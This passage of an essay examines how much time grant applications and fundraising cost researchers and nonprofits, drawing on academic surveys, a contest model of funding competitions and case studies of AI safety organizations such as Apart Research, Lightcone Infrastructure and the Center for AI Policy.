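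Von Hippel and von Hippel also estimated that a success rate of about 20 percent would drive at least half of active researchers away from federal funding. They based this on a calculation, not on observations of people leaving. At that rate, someone who submits one proposal a year, roughly the average in their sample, has a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of winning nothing in three years, and the von Hippels expected most people who won nothing for that long to give up. Submitting two a year cuts the chance to 26 percent but doubles the work.

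The survey suggests that applicants' odds differ a great deal, although that calculation treats them as equal. Of 35 researchers who had won a grant in 2009–11 and applied again in 2012, 17 succeeded. Of 15 who had won nothing in the earlier period and applied again, one succeeded, or 7 percent. That rate is very rough because the group is so small, and past winners may have had better ideas. Still, the gap greatly changes the value of an application. For the invented $20,000 grant, an applicant with a 50 percent chance keeps 65 percent of the expected income, while one with a 7 percent chance loses about $1,670 per application on average.

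*Impact of Declining Proposal Success Rates on Scientific Productivity* (Cushman, Hoeksema and colleagues, 2015), by an advisory group on American astronomy, compares proposals and grants in papers instead of dollars. It estimates that writing a proposal takes time in which an astronomer could have produced 0.41 to 0.48 of a published paper, while a grant makes about 7.9 papers possible. Below a success rate of about 6 percent, then, writing proposals prevents more papers than the grants produce. At 20 percent, a NASA proposal brings an expected 1.58 papers and prevents 0.48, so about 70 percent of the expected gain remains. The figure of 7.9 probably overstates the grants' effect, since some of those papers would have appeared anyway.

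Australian medical researchers reported spending even longer. Herbert and colleagues surveyed people who had applied to the country's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012 and received 285 responses. Applicants spent an average of 34 working days on a proposal, and 21 percent of proposals were funded. *A survey of early-career researchers in Australia* gives the total as 550 working years, of which 435 went into proposals that failed. *Can't We Do Better* splits the average into 38 days for a new proposal and 28 for a resubmitted one, so reusing old work saved about a quarter of the time. One researcher who tracked the hours, in *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, spent 80 to 100 hours on each proposal and found that reuse saved almost no time, because even closely related proposals needed different research plans to fit each funder.

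The newest figures come from Britain. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people involved in four grant and fellowship schemes between April 2022 and June 2023. The median lead investigator spent 25 days preparing an application, and the median co-investigator spent six. Applicants' time, including their replies to reviewers, cost about £21,700 per application, or under 3 percent of the average request of £849,000. Because only 23 percent of applications succeeded, applicants' time cost about 11 percent of the money awarded. Reviewers and panel members brought the total to 13 percent.

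That 11 percent is close to the 11.5 percent lost on the invented $400,000 grant, but the British figure leaves out reporting and values hours at salary plus payroll costs. If a researcher's hour is worth three times that, the loss is a third. Fewer than one in ten applicants answered the survey, and those who found the process painful may have been more likely to reply. The survey also doesn't show that spending more time on an application helps win a grant. Winners spent slightly more days than losers in the raw figures, but fewer once Pollitt and colleagues adjusted for other differences.

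European Union grants seem to cost more to apply for. *Study on the proposal evaluation system for the EU R&I framework programme* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Feijao and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Europe study for the European Commission, examined Horizon 2020, the EU's research program for 2014 to 2020. According to Pollitt and colleagues, it found that applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 on a multi-stage one. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation that put the cost of writing proposals at 30 to 50 percent of the program's funding.

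Schweiger and colleagues treat 25 to 50 days as the normal range for a proposal. At success rates of 10 to 25 percent, that means 100 to 500 days of work for each funded project. Nearly all these numbers are people's own estimates, often made months later, and some cover only the lead investigator while others cover the whole team.

### How long foundation grants take

Private foundations usually require much less staff time. Bearman wrote for Project Streamline, a campaign by American foundation and nonprofit associations to simplify applications and reports. The campaign commissioned figures from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which had surveyed the grantees of 170 foundations between 2003 and 2007. The median grantee spent 20 hours on application and selection and 10 on reporting. The averages were 27 and 20 hours because a minority of grants took far longer.

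Neither the size of the grant nor the size of the organization predicted the hours well. In a separate survey of 858 foundations, 66 percent did not vary their requirements with the size of the grant, and 72 percent had no simpler process for organizations they had funded before. Small funders could be especially demanding. Staff at one university spent up to six hours on one question from a small funder that wanted data broken down in an unusual way.

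If applying and reporting take the same hours whatever the amount, grants below a certain size aren't worth seeking. With 20 hours to apply, 10 to report, an hour worth $100 and a success rate of 25 percent, each application costs $2,250 on average, and the group breaks even on a grant of $9,000. That falls between the two limits Bearman's focus groups mentioned. At $250 an hour, the break-even grant is $22,500, so the person who ignored anything under $25,000 had good reason to.

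Foundations have since cut some of this work. Malmgren's *Before and After 2020* (2023) compared the same 61 American funders before the pandemic and in 2021 or 2022. The median time on proposals fell from 20 hours to 15, and the time on reports fell from eight hours a year to six. Under the same assumptions as before, the break-even size of a one-year grant drops from $9,000 to $6,600. But these funders had paid for at least two surveys of their grantees, so they probably cared more than most funders about wasting people's time.

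Grantees of the Overdeck Family Foundation reported spending a median of 60 hours on its grant processes, up from 40 in 2023. Newer grantees spent more time (69 hours) than long-standing ones (50 hours). *Why Do We Bother* (Bolduc, 2021) estimates that monitoring, reporting and evaluation take about eight hours a year for a typical grant, and often 30 hours or more over its life.

All these surveys went to grantees, so they leave out rejected applicants. If rejected applicants spend as long as winners, a median of 15 hours per application means 60 hours per grant at a success rate of 25 percent. The surveys also cover only one funder at a time. In a RAND case study that Bearman cites, complying with all its funders' requests took one nonprofit 11 percent of its budget and 44 percent of its time. One organization can't represent the rest, but the difference between 44 percent of its time and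 a few dozen hours per grant shows how much work counting hours grant by grant can miss.

British researchers have tried to include failed applications in their estimates. Giving Evidence's *Understanding and reducing the system costs of foundations application processes* (2022) put the cost to British charities of applying to foundations at £900 million a year or more, and cited research suggesting that a third of applications are ineligible. *Why the system for charities applying to foundations is so expensive* (2022), also by Giving Evidence, put the minimum cost at 5.6 percent of the money raised across all charities and 17.5 percent among small ones.

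An earlier release from the same project gave much higher figures. According to Civil Society's *Charity sector spends £900m a year applying for grant funding, report finds* (2022), applications cost charities with incomes up to £100,000 about 38 percent of their grant income, compared with 35 percent for those with incomes up to £1 million and 16 percent for larger ones. Giving Evidence calls its later figures conservative, which may explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. Both sets of figures come from a model rather than time records, so they are better evidence that small charities spend a larger share of their grant income on applications than of how large that share is.

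### Why competition can use up the money

The net grant formula treats the success rate and the application hours as fixed. In a competition, though, the two are connected, because applicants have a reason to write stronger proposals when fewer of them can win. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) works out the consequences using contest theory, the branch of economics that studies people who spend effort to win a prize.

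In their model a funder can support a fixed share of a large number of scientists, each with one project. The funder wants the most valuable projects but can't observe their value, so it ranks the proposals. The proposals are of no other use to it. Each scientist chooses how strong a proposal to write, and gets

(v + v₀) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

The project's scientific value is v, and v₀ is any private reward for winning, such as a promotion. The strength of the proposal is x, and η(x) is the chance that a proposal of that strength wins. The research that the scientist gives up to write it is c(v, x), but the scientist recovers a share k of that loss because writing sharpens the idea. The funder can learn about the projects by ranking proposals because a strong proposal takes less time away from research when the project is good than when it is poor.

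Suppose reviewers make no mistakes and there are no private rewards. If winning proposals are easy to write, scientists with slightly worse projects will match them, and the winners will have to do better. This stops only when the best of the losing scientists would have to spend as much on a proposal as the grant is worth to them. Those scientists then don't apply, but the winners still have to write proposals good enough to keep them out.

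In a simplified example, ten groups have projects worth $100,000, $90,000 and so on down to $10,000, and a proposal of a given strength costs every group the same. If the funder makes five grants, the sixth group, whose project is worth $50,000, would spend up to $50,000 to win one. Each of the top five must therefore spend about $50,000 to stay ahead.

| Grants made | Value of the funded projects | Each winner spends | Share of the value used up |
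|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $520,000 | $20,000 | 31% |
| 5 | $400,000 | $50,000 | 63% |
| 2 | $190,000 | $80,000 | 84% |
| 1 | $100,000 | $90,000 | 90% |

With fewer grants, the average winning project is better, but the best losing project is better too, so winners have to spend more to stay ahead. The value left after that spending falls from $45,000 per grant when there are eight to $10,000 when there is one.

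In Gross and Bergstrom's model, good projects take less effort to write up, so their scientists keep more of a grant's value. Even so, with the model's illustrative values and reviewers who make no mistakes, writing uses up about 58 percent of the value of the funded research when 45 percent of applicants win, and 78 percent when 15 percent win. As the number of grants shrinks toward one, the last grant adds nothing to science.

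Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces wasted effort in the model. If a panel can't tell an excellent proposal from a very good one, the best applicants gain little by perfecting theirs, so they stop sooner. Competition then doesn't use up the full value of the funded research even when only one applicant wins, although the waste still grows faster than that value as success rates fall. Private rewards increase the waste. A scientist who needs a grant for promotion will spend more time on the proposal, and if everyone does the same, the extra work doesn't change who wins. When few can win, the program can then do science more harm than good.

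Gross and Bergstrom did not base their model's values on data, so these percentages are not measurements. They do show more generally that efficiency must eventually fall as the number of grants shrinks. They also assume that applicants have learned from experience how hard to work, which suits an annual competition better than a new funder's first call.

Gross and Bergstrom offer one piece of real-world evidence, which they call an anecdote. In 2014 the Australian council that Herbert and colleagues had studied halved the length of its application form, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. In the model, how hard people work depends on the value of the prize and the number of winners, not on the length of the form. Their main remedy, a partial lottery, makes extra polish less valuable. The falling hours at Malmgren's 61 foundations point the other way, though those foundations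 may have been judging each group on its merits rather than ranking hundreds of proposals against one another.

### Whether writing proposals improves the research

Gross and Bergstrom assumed that the clearer thinking scientists gain from writing a proposal is worth a third of the work they put into it. In their model, raising that share would not reduce the waste, because scientists would respond by putting more work into their proposals. A benefit to other people could make up for the waste, because scientists don't weigh it when they decide how hard to work. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2024) used a survey of American professors to look for signs that writing proposals has scientific value. The 2,640 professors he studied, all of whom expected to spend time raising money, planned to spend an average of seven hours a week on it over the next five years,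 compared with about 20 on research.

Myers found that, among professors who expected to raise similar amounts, those who planned more time on fundraising did not plan significantly less time on research. By contrast, 10 percent more time on teaching, administration and other duties went with almost 3 percent less time on research. Myers's explanation is that writing proposals improves projects, which makes them worth more research time.

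The result is weaker than it sounds because the hours are forecasts, not records, and only 3 percent of the people invited completed the survey. Scientists with exciting ideas may also plan more fundraising and more research, and Myers could only partly adjust for this. When he measured the effect in hours instead of percentages, an extra hour of fundraising was associated with about six minutes less research, compared with more than 20 minutes less for an extra hour of other duties. Another test, meant to isolate the effect of competition, found no loss of research hours, but its margin of error was over half an hour either way. The safest reading is that fundraising displaces less research than committee work does. Professors may do the fundraising in the evenings, which the survey would not show.

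Myers also cites a 2018 survey in which scientists said that about 38 percent of the time they spent on federal grant proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. He treats this as a minimum, since respondents to a survey about the burden of applications have a reason to give a low number. If 38 percent of application hours are useful research, the organization keeps 58 percent of the expected income from the hypothetical $20,000 grant instead of 35 percent, and 92 percent from the $400,000 grant instead of 88.5 percent. The correction matters most for small grants, where the cost of applying takes up most of the expected income.

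Myers then added a public benefit from proposal writing to Gross and Bergstrom's model. If the benefit is large enough, tougher competition can raise the total value of a grant program, because it makes more people do useful work on their ideas. But this conclusion depends on how fast the benefit grows with effort, which Myers had to assume. Under one version of the assumption, the benefits exactly cancel the costs, and the success rate makes no difference.

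Applicants report benefits from applying. In the survey by von Hippel and von Hippel, psychologists rated these benefits at 5.2 out of 7 on average and astronomers at 4.7. Respondents credited applying with clearer scientific thinking more than with new collaborations. In the British survey, 80 percent said that applying advanced their thinking at least somewhat, and 85 percent said that it helped them find collaborators. Schweiger and colleagues point out that scientists can also refine and share ideas without competing for money, and might share more freely if they were not rivals. None of these surveys compared 116 hours on a proposal with 116 hours on a pilot study or a long discussion with colleagues, as a fair test would.

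Grantees seem to benefit from applying even when they don't spend many hours on it. Malmgren found that they rated the selection process as more helpful after 2020, although they were spending a quarter less time on it. A possible reason is that grantees in Bearman's data found an application helpful when the foundation's staff talked with them and explained what the foundation wanted, and it hardly mattered whether the process included a written proposal or a site visit. Grantees benefit less from reporting. According to Bolduc, the question on whether reporting strengthened the grantee got the lowest ratings of the more than 40 questions in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's grantee survey.

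### What carries over to small nonprofits

A small research group that answers an open call is in much the same position as an academic. In the grantmaking.ai round of July 2026, just under 6 percent of applicants succeeded, and the expected income was about $1,700 per applicant. If each applicant had spent 17 hours applying, at $100 an hour, their combined costs would have equaled the total awarded. Schweiger and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a private call in computer science funded two of 1,090 applications with $120,000 in total. Applicants to that call would have broken even as a group if each application had cost $110 to prepare.

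The contest model, in which a funder ranks proposals and awards a fixed number of grants, often fits larger private funders less well. Coefficient Giving, for example, finds most of its grantees itself and can fund more groups if it finds more good ones, so one group's better proposal doesn't necessarily push another out.

Such funders can also reject applicants early. Suppose that the $20,000 application begins with a five-hour first stage, that a third of applicants go on to the remaining 25 hours of work, and that three-quarters of those win. The overall success rate is still 25 percent, but the average applicant spends 13 hours applying instead of 30 and keeps 68 percent of the grant's expected income instead of 35. The saving disappears if the funder asks for most of the work before it decides. Open Philanthropy admitted in its policy on paying declined applicants that it sometimes asks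 senior people for substantial time without guaranteeing a grant.

When funders look for grantees themselves, groups compete to be noticed. Gross and Bergstrom see an advantage in funding people for finished research, because the effort that wins the money is then useful in itself. They also warn that this approach favors those who are already successful and can shut newcomers out. The hours a new group spends becoming known to a funder belong in a (the application hours), even though they aren't spent filling out a form.

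A nonprofit applying to a typical foundation should expect to spend closer to 15 to 20 hours than the academic figure of 171, unless it is seeking a government research grant. But most professors draw a university salary while they write proposals, whereas a nonprofit has to pay for its director's failed applications out of general support.

Rejection also hurts a nonprofit more than a professor, because most professors keep their jobs, while a group of ten that runs out of money has to lay people off. In the contest model, saving those jobs acts like a large private reward, which leads groups to put more work into an application than the project alone would justify. This may be reasonable for a group that is almost out of money, but if many groups are in that position, each has to work harder on its applications to compete with the others.

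Past winners probably have an advantage here too, since the funder already knows them. If renewing the $20,000 grant takes the same 30 hours but succeeds 80 percent of the time, 76 percent of the expected income is left after the cost of staff time. A director with 30 hours to spare should usually spend them on the renewal before approaching a new funder.

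## What AI safety leaders report about fundraising and lost work

Directors complain about much more than the hours each application takes. A director who spends 15 hours on an application may also be unable to hire for five months, or may change the next project to suit the funder. Several AI safety leaders have described such problems in public, usually while asking for money, which gave them a reason to stress how close they were to shutting down and how little they were to blame. Few of them measured their time, so their accounts are better evidence of how fundraising interferes with work than of how much work is lost.

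### How fundraising displaces work

The most obvious loss is staff time. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, had no fundraiser until October 2024. Until then, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote every application himself, which took time away from drafting model legislation, managing the staff and recruiting.

Fundraising also interrupts the time left for other work. Funders send questions on their own schedule, and application deadlines stay fixed even when a paper is due. A director who stops halfway through a research plan to answer a funder for half an hour also loses the time it takes to get back into the plan, but a record of fundraising hours would include only the half hour.

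Hiring and planning stall while a funding decision is pending. A group with four months of money can't honestly offer someone a year's job, and a good candidate may not wait for the decision. If the group of ten wants a new researcher in January and its main funder answers in June, it goes five months without that person's work, even if the application took only 15 hours. It also saves five months of salary, so the loss is the value of the work minus that salary.

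Finally, groups change their plans to suit the money. Apart Research, which trains people for AI safety work, found it fairly easy to get funding for specific research projects but hard to get it for its general training programs. Its leaders said they could have moved toward topics with open funding calls, but this would have gone against their idea of how to help. CAIP needed salaries for its whole team, yet one of its last applications was for a single project on chemical and biological risks from AI. It was also setting up a partner charity because a private donor had pledged money to that charity rather than to CAIP.

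### Why a director's hour can be worth more than the wage

A day the director spends on a funding application costs a day's pay if somebody else can do the director's other work for the same pay. A group of ten often has nobody else who can. The director may be the only person who knows enough to decide which of two projects to drop, or to persuade a researcher to stay. That work is then delayed, which holds up the people who depend on it.

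In the group of ten, the director costs $200,000 a year, or about $3,850 a week, and everything else the group pays for costs about $30,800 a week. If a week of fundraising by the director slows everyone else by 10 percent, the group loses another $3,080 of work, which brings the cost of that week to 1.8 times the director's pay. For the cost to reach three times the director's pay, as assumed earlier for this group, the others would have to lose a quarter of their week. That could happen in a week when the research plan needs a decision, but it is very unlikely to happen every week of the year.

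Pay is a low starting point for valuing staff time, because many nonprofits pay people less than they could earn elsewhere. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong and the Berkeley conference campus Lighthaven. He says his staff earn roughly 70 percent of what industry would pay them. At the industry rate, an hour of their time is worth about 1.4 times their wage, before counting anyone else's lost work.

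Habryka has also estimated what his own time is worth to Lightcone, which few directors do. His figure was about $700,000 a year, or $337 an hour, which is about three times the roughly $230,000 per person that Lightcone spent on its six core staff in 2024. He took no salary because he donated more to Lightcone than it would have paid him. At his hourly figure, each application for the invented $20,000 grant loses nearly $6,000 on average, while an application for the $400,000 grant still keeps 61 percent of its expected income.

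This is one director's judgment about himself, made while explaining why running a grant round for other people had been expensive. He added that the cost would rise as a project took more of his time. That seems right for most directors, who can fit in an hour of fundraising a week by skipping a minor meeting but would have to give up important work to spend twenty.

The work a director gives up to fundraise can also be worth less when money is running out. Planning next year's research has little value if the organization will close before then, so a director with a month of runway should usually drop other work and raise money. The other work still suffers, but spending fewer hours on fundraising at that point would not save it.

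### Apart Research's public campaign

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions, called hackathons, and helps the best participants turn their projects into papers. In spring 2025, it asked the public for $954,800 to cover 12 months, 40 percent more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12. Staff pay for the equivalent of eight full-time people made up $691,200 of the budget. Programs and travel took $156,000, and the remaining $107,600 went to overhead, including a fee to the organization that handled its accounts and charitable status. Its existing money ran out in June, and the campaign had 21 days to run.

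Apart published what it would do at each level of funding.

| Amount raised | What Apart could do |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Keep a presence and some automated tools, but cut staff and all programs |
| $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Continue until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue into 2026 |

A team that does not know which row it will be in can't promise a six-month fellowship to anyone.

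Apart's leaders explained the emergency when a past donor asked why the group had no reserve. Apart had many sources of support, including dozens of event sponsors, research grants and paid collaborations, but for general support it depended mostly on three funders: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Apart had done better than its previous Long-Term Future Fund grant required and felt confident of a renewal, but the fund turned it down. By Apart's account, its proposal was the second-highest rated of those its grantmaker handled, and the fund, itself short of money, rejected it because it was too large. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, and slow answers left little time for a backup plan.

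For the campaign, the team wrote an impact report, reran parts of its impact evaluation, gathered 36 testimonials for its donation page, posted a proposal on Manifund and answered questions online. Early on, the Manifund page had raised $346 of the $10,000 it needed before Apart would receive anything. The team had been surprised by how much funders cared about personal stories, which hardly fit in an application limited to 200 words.

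In their answer to the past donor, written during the campaign, Apart's leaders also listed seven things they could have done differently. Three would have taken almost no time: not expecting funding to grow with AI, not hiring on the basis of past income growth, and not treating earlier grants as a forecast of later ones. The other four would have meant more fundraising: tracking which funders were short of money, spending more time with funders in San Francisco and London, telling the AI safety community more about their work, and seeking donors outside the field. They expected the publicity to take about six months to produce results and the new donors about two years. A group that follows this advice has to start long before it needs the money, when staff can most easily spend the time on other work.

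They also thought AI safety groups had grown complacent because a few donors had paid for so much, whereas nonprofits in other fields commonly spend years courting wealthy people and employ whole teams to do it. They still considered AI safety funders much better than some large foundations, which can take a year to answer and offer no feedback.

Apart Research survived as a smaller organization. By November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for, and was turning away qualified people it had no capacity to support. It had still run five hackathons since June, the biggest of which drew over 1,000 participants. It wanted about $80,000 to hire someone for communications, $90,000 for a research manager and $100,000 for an engineer. Its leadership was also changing. Co-founder Esben Kran moved from chief executive to chairman, but filled in as chief executive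 while the board looked for a successor. He was also building a for-profit sister organization. Apart's account doesn't give enough information to separate the effects of the campaign from those of the leadership change.

### Lightcone's move to private donors

Lightcone Infrastructure lost most of its institutional funding in about two years. Its late 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, names the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF as three large funders. The Future Fund closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Habryka spent most of his energy in 2023 on the legal defense, far more than keeping a funder normally takes.

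Open Philanthropy's main donors then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone because they wanted to leave the kind of community building it does. SFF kept giving, but about half of its grant recommenders usually had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone because of personal ties. Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, had also helped pay for the settlement with FTX's estate. In return, Lightcone would receive only half of what SFF recommended for it until the withheld half totaled $1.29 million. Habryka estimated very roughly that all this left Lightcone with a sixth of its earlier funding. Its spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million.

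Habryka argues that none of these funders had come to think less of the work. A public comment by Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, gives this some support. Rose wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, but was unsure whether Open Philanthropy would have kept funding Lightcone if it had been free to. A group that does good work can still lose its funding when a funder changes its mind about a whole field.

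Habryka spent 10 to 20 percent of his time over five years choosing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. To avoid a conflict of interest, Lightcone Infrastructure had never applied to that fund or to its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund.

Individuals filled much of the gap. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave $1 million in 2023. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank at the time of its late 2024 campaign, which aimed for $3 million and raised just over $2 million. Grants from SFF and, after all, the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 let Lightcone make a postponed $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven.

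A year later, Lightcone again had less than a month of runway. It said it would close if it raised under $1.4 million, could carry on as before with $2 million, and hoped for $3 million. With $2 million, it could probably also pay for one more large project and one or two new people, so those hires had to wait for the campaign. By March 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation site Every.org showed $1,404,191 from 64 supporters, though Lightcone may also have raised money elsewhere.

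Raising money from individuals involves different work from applying to a foundation. Habryka's appeal ran to almost 15,000 words and included estimates of the value of Lightcone's projects and an interactive chart of its finances. He invited donors to email or text him. Donors could get a T-shirt for $1,000, a plaque for $2,000, or their name on a room or a gazebo for $20,000. Those in Germany, Switzerland and Britain needed separate arrangements to get tax relief.

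Most of the work in Lightcone's campaign hardly grows with the number of donors, because all 64 can read the same post. A typical foundation grant takes 60 hours of applications at a 25 percent success rate. If each donor had required that much, Lightcone would have needed 3,840 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. If the whole campaign took Habryka 200 hours, which is a guess, his time would cost $67,400 at his own rate of $337 an hour, or just over 3 percent of a $2 million campaign. Three times as many hours would still cost only about 10 percent. Few groups could copy this, since Lightcone runs a website that many of its donors had read for years.

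Lightcone may have lost more to repeated funding emergencies than to writing fundraising appeals. If it raised only the minimum, it planned to borrow against a building it owns next to Lighthaven. It expected the loan, which a reserve would have made unnecessary, to take a few weeks of staff time, cost $70,000 a year in interest, and reduce Lighthaven's income by $30,000 to $50,000 a year.

### The Center for AI Policy's last appeal

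CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers and reached ten staff in January 2025. It averaged about six full-time equivalents over its life. In under two years, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and wrote a full draft of an AI safety law.

Fundraising was easy at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new person took about 80 hours and raising a year of that person's pay took about one. The one-hour figure is probably too low, because he was also writing all the applications that year and it seems to leave out the work that made donors want the call. Still, it is one of the few such estimates an AI safety director has published, and it shows how little time fundraising can take when donors are eager.

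In 2025, CAIP asked eight funders for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund, and got nothing from any of them. Its income fell by more than half. According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work; some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

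In May 2025 he published an appeal. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000, enough to pay its staff until the end of the month. It had five possible sources of significant money left. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, would announce its decisions in June. A grant from SFF would probably arrive in September or October. Any money from the Siegel Foundation, which had not yet agreed to accept an application, would probably arrive toward the end of the year. The private donor's pledge depended on delayed paperwork at the tax authority, and an application on Manifund was competing with dozens of others. Even if all five had paid out, the money would barely have covered the year.

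He saw no way to save money by cutting staff, because two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress. He also kept the fundraiser because he thought a professional usually brings in more than they cost. Some employees were looking for other jobs, with his encouragement. People get less done while job hunting, and CAIP would have had to replace some of these employees even if the money had arrived. CAIP closed after the appeal, which was the first of six planned posts, most of them about why donors should spend more on advocacy.

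Green-Lowe wrote that the shortfall did not come from poor planning. A former colleague later gave a more mixed account, in which CAIP had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early because of disagreements over its direction. People who knew the funders told the colleague that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. If so, spending more time on fundraising and approaching more funders might not have saved CAIP.

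The eight refusals also matter for any group counting on a wide set of funders. If each funder had an independent one-in-four chance of saying yes, all eight would refuse only 10 percent of the time. Either CAIP was unlucky, its chances were worse than that, or the funders' decisions were linked. Some people in the field suspected that the other funders had followed Open Philanthropy, but someone who knew several of them said they were happy to differ from it and had their own reasons. Even if funders don't copy one another, they may refuse because they notice the same faults, and a group can then spend eight times the hours without getting eight separate chances.

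### Waiting for an answer

JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, and closed it partly so that he would never have to apply for grants again. The group had won grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, but it ran out of money while waiting for another grant decision. Hepburn lost sleep over the wait and worried that another follow-up email would seem pushy. Even if the grant had come through, he would not have continued after that money ran out.

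He complains mainly about uncertainty rather than delay. He argues that an applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35, because the first can plan around the date while the second spends the last five days wondering whether to write to the funder, look for a job or warn the staff. Publishing the median response time doesn't solve this, because about half of applicants wait longer and can't tell whether they will wait another day or another three months.

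For this reason, Hepburn said that if he were applying now, he would set his own deadline for an answer and withdraw the application the next morning if none had come. This ends the uncertainty, but some applicants would lose grants that would have arrived late. It makes more sense for someone who could take another job than for a director whose ten employees would rather wait another week.

Hepburn would also run a fund in fixed rounds that close after 90 days, with a promised decision date that the fund could easily meet. Habryka, who had helped make such funding decisions, objected that some of the best grants need an answer within days and that applications differ greatly in how long they take to judge. Hepburn replied that separate funds should handle urgent requests, instead of one form serving everybody and promising nothing definite.

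Renewals troubled him more than first applications. He wrote that a person who has worked on a grant for a year and loses it after a written review feels fired by someone they have never met. He also objected to funders that give a project only part of the money it needs, intending to see how it goes, and are then disappointed with the result.

After Hepburn announced the closure, others told him about similar experiences. Some had received funding more than once but still left their projects, or the field, because they did not want to apply again. At least one had drafted an account but was not comfortable publishing it, which is understandable when a few funders decide who gets paid. These reports are secondhand and come from people who had a reason to seek him out, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that published accounts miss many of the people who gave up.

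### Leaders who found it easier

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to stop the development of the most advanced AI, is the clearest counterexample. Its director had never raised money before and did all the fundraising alone. The group still had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and SFF, but not Open Philanthropy. The director thought PauseAI US was probably in better shape than most charities in its community, with more varied income, less risk from losing any one donor and more control over its mission.

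The director was responding to a suggestion that the group was struggling to raise money, and so had a reason to sound confident. The director also didn't say how many hours fundraising took. One person did all of it, for many funders, which could have taken little of the director's time or a great deal. The example does show that a small group can find several funders without a fundraiser and without Open Philanthropy, even for work that some donors dislike.

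How quickly an organization can raise money depends heavily on who is asking. *Find funding fast* includes a note from the founder of Surplus, an incubator for software startups, who raised $1.5 million within about a month of launching it. In the same month, the founder interviewed 20 applicants and began sending acceptances. Manifund is one of the two organizations behind Surplus, so its founder started with contacts that most new directors would need years to build. Several funders committed money at once to FAR.AI, a much larger group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists what the group could then plan, including a technical governance team, fellowships for more than 20 people a year and a third annual workshop.

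Fundraising may also help some directors plan better, as many academics say it does for them. Apart Research describes something similar. It held strategy retreats during its 2025 campaign and came away with new priorities, more frequent hackathons and a different structure. It also used what it had learned from evaluating its own impact, which it had to present to donors. But Apart was facing closure and changing its chief executive, so it would probably have rethought its plans anyway, and the fundraising may have contributed little.

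Apart's leaders thought their applications had suffered from too little conversation with funders. They often learned of funders' doubts only after the decision, when it was too late to address them. They said grantmakers had been quite excited whenever the two sides managed to talk at length. More of these conversations would have taken more staff time, but might have led to both a grant and a better plan.

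### Many funders or too little money

In most of these cases, organizations lost work because they were short of money, rather than because they had to deal with many funders. Neither Apart nor CAIP would have needed an emergency appeal if its funders had given twice as much, and both would still have had to look for more money even if the same small amount had come from a single funder.

Some of the work does increase with the number of donors. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers do their first research projects, is a small example. During a campaign for the camp's next round, SFF promised to match up to $50,000 more in gifts until March 31, 2026. Each donor had to send AI Safety Camp a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them, so ten gifts of $5,000 would require ten receipts instead of the one needed for a single $50,000 gift. Lightcone's plaques and foreign tax arrangements are also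 work of this kind, as are the separate applications and reports that each institution requires. This work recurs every year, even when the group has plenty of money.

Emergency fundraising takes more staff time at once than routine fundraising. Nobody has published how much time Apart's campaign took, but a quarter of the working time of eight people for three weeks would be 240 hours. Under the foundation figures used earlier, winning one new grant and reporting on it for a year takes 66 hours, including time spent on failed applications. The campaign would therefore have taken as much time as winning and reporting on between three and four new grants, or fewer than two if it took only a tenth of the team's time.

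The comparison favors looking for new funders early only if they would pay for the same thing as the current ones. Apart had plenty of supporters, but most paid for particular projects or events, so they could not replace the general support it lost. CAIP approached many funders, and none agreed to support it. Another 66 hours of fundraising might have given either group a real chance of survival, or it might have led only to another refusal.

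Conditions have also changed since 2025. *Regranting in 2026* describes a field in which money, researchers and projects are all growing very fast, and faster than the capacity to match them with each other. A group that funders already like may now raise money as quickly as CAIP did in 2024, but one they don't know may wait as long as before because grantmakers have more applications to read.

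## Whether more sources of income make a nonprofit safer

Apart Research had dozens of supporters in 2025 but still needed an emergency appeal when two of its main funders gave less than it had hoped. It had little resilience (the ability to keep working after a major funder leaves). Many studies have tested whether nonprofits with more varied income are safer, but most counted kinds of income rather than funders, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether a research group should seek funding from another foundation.

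### Two measures of dependence

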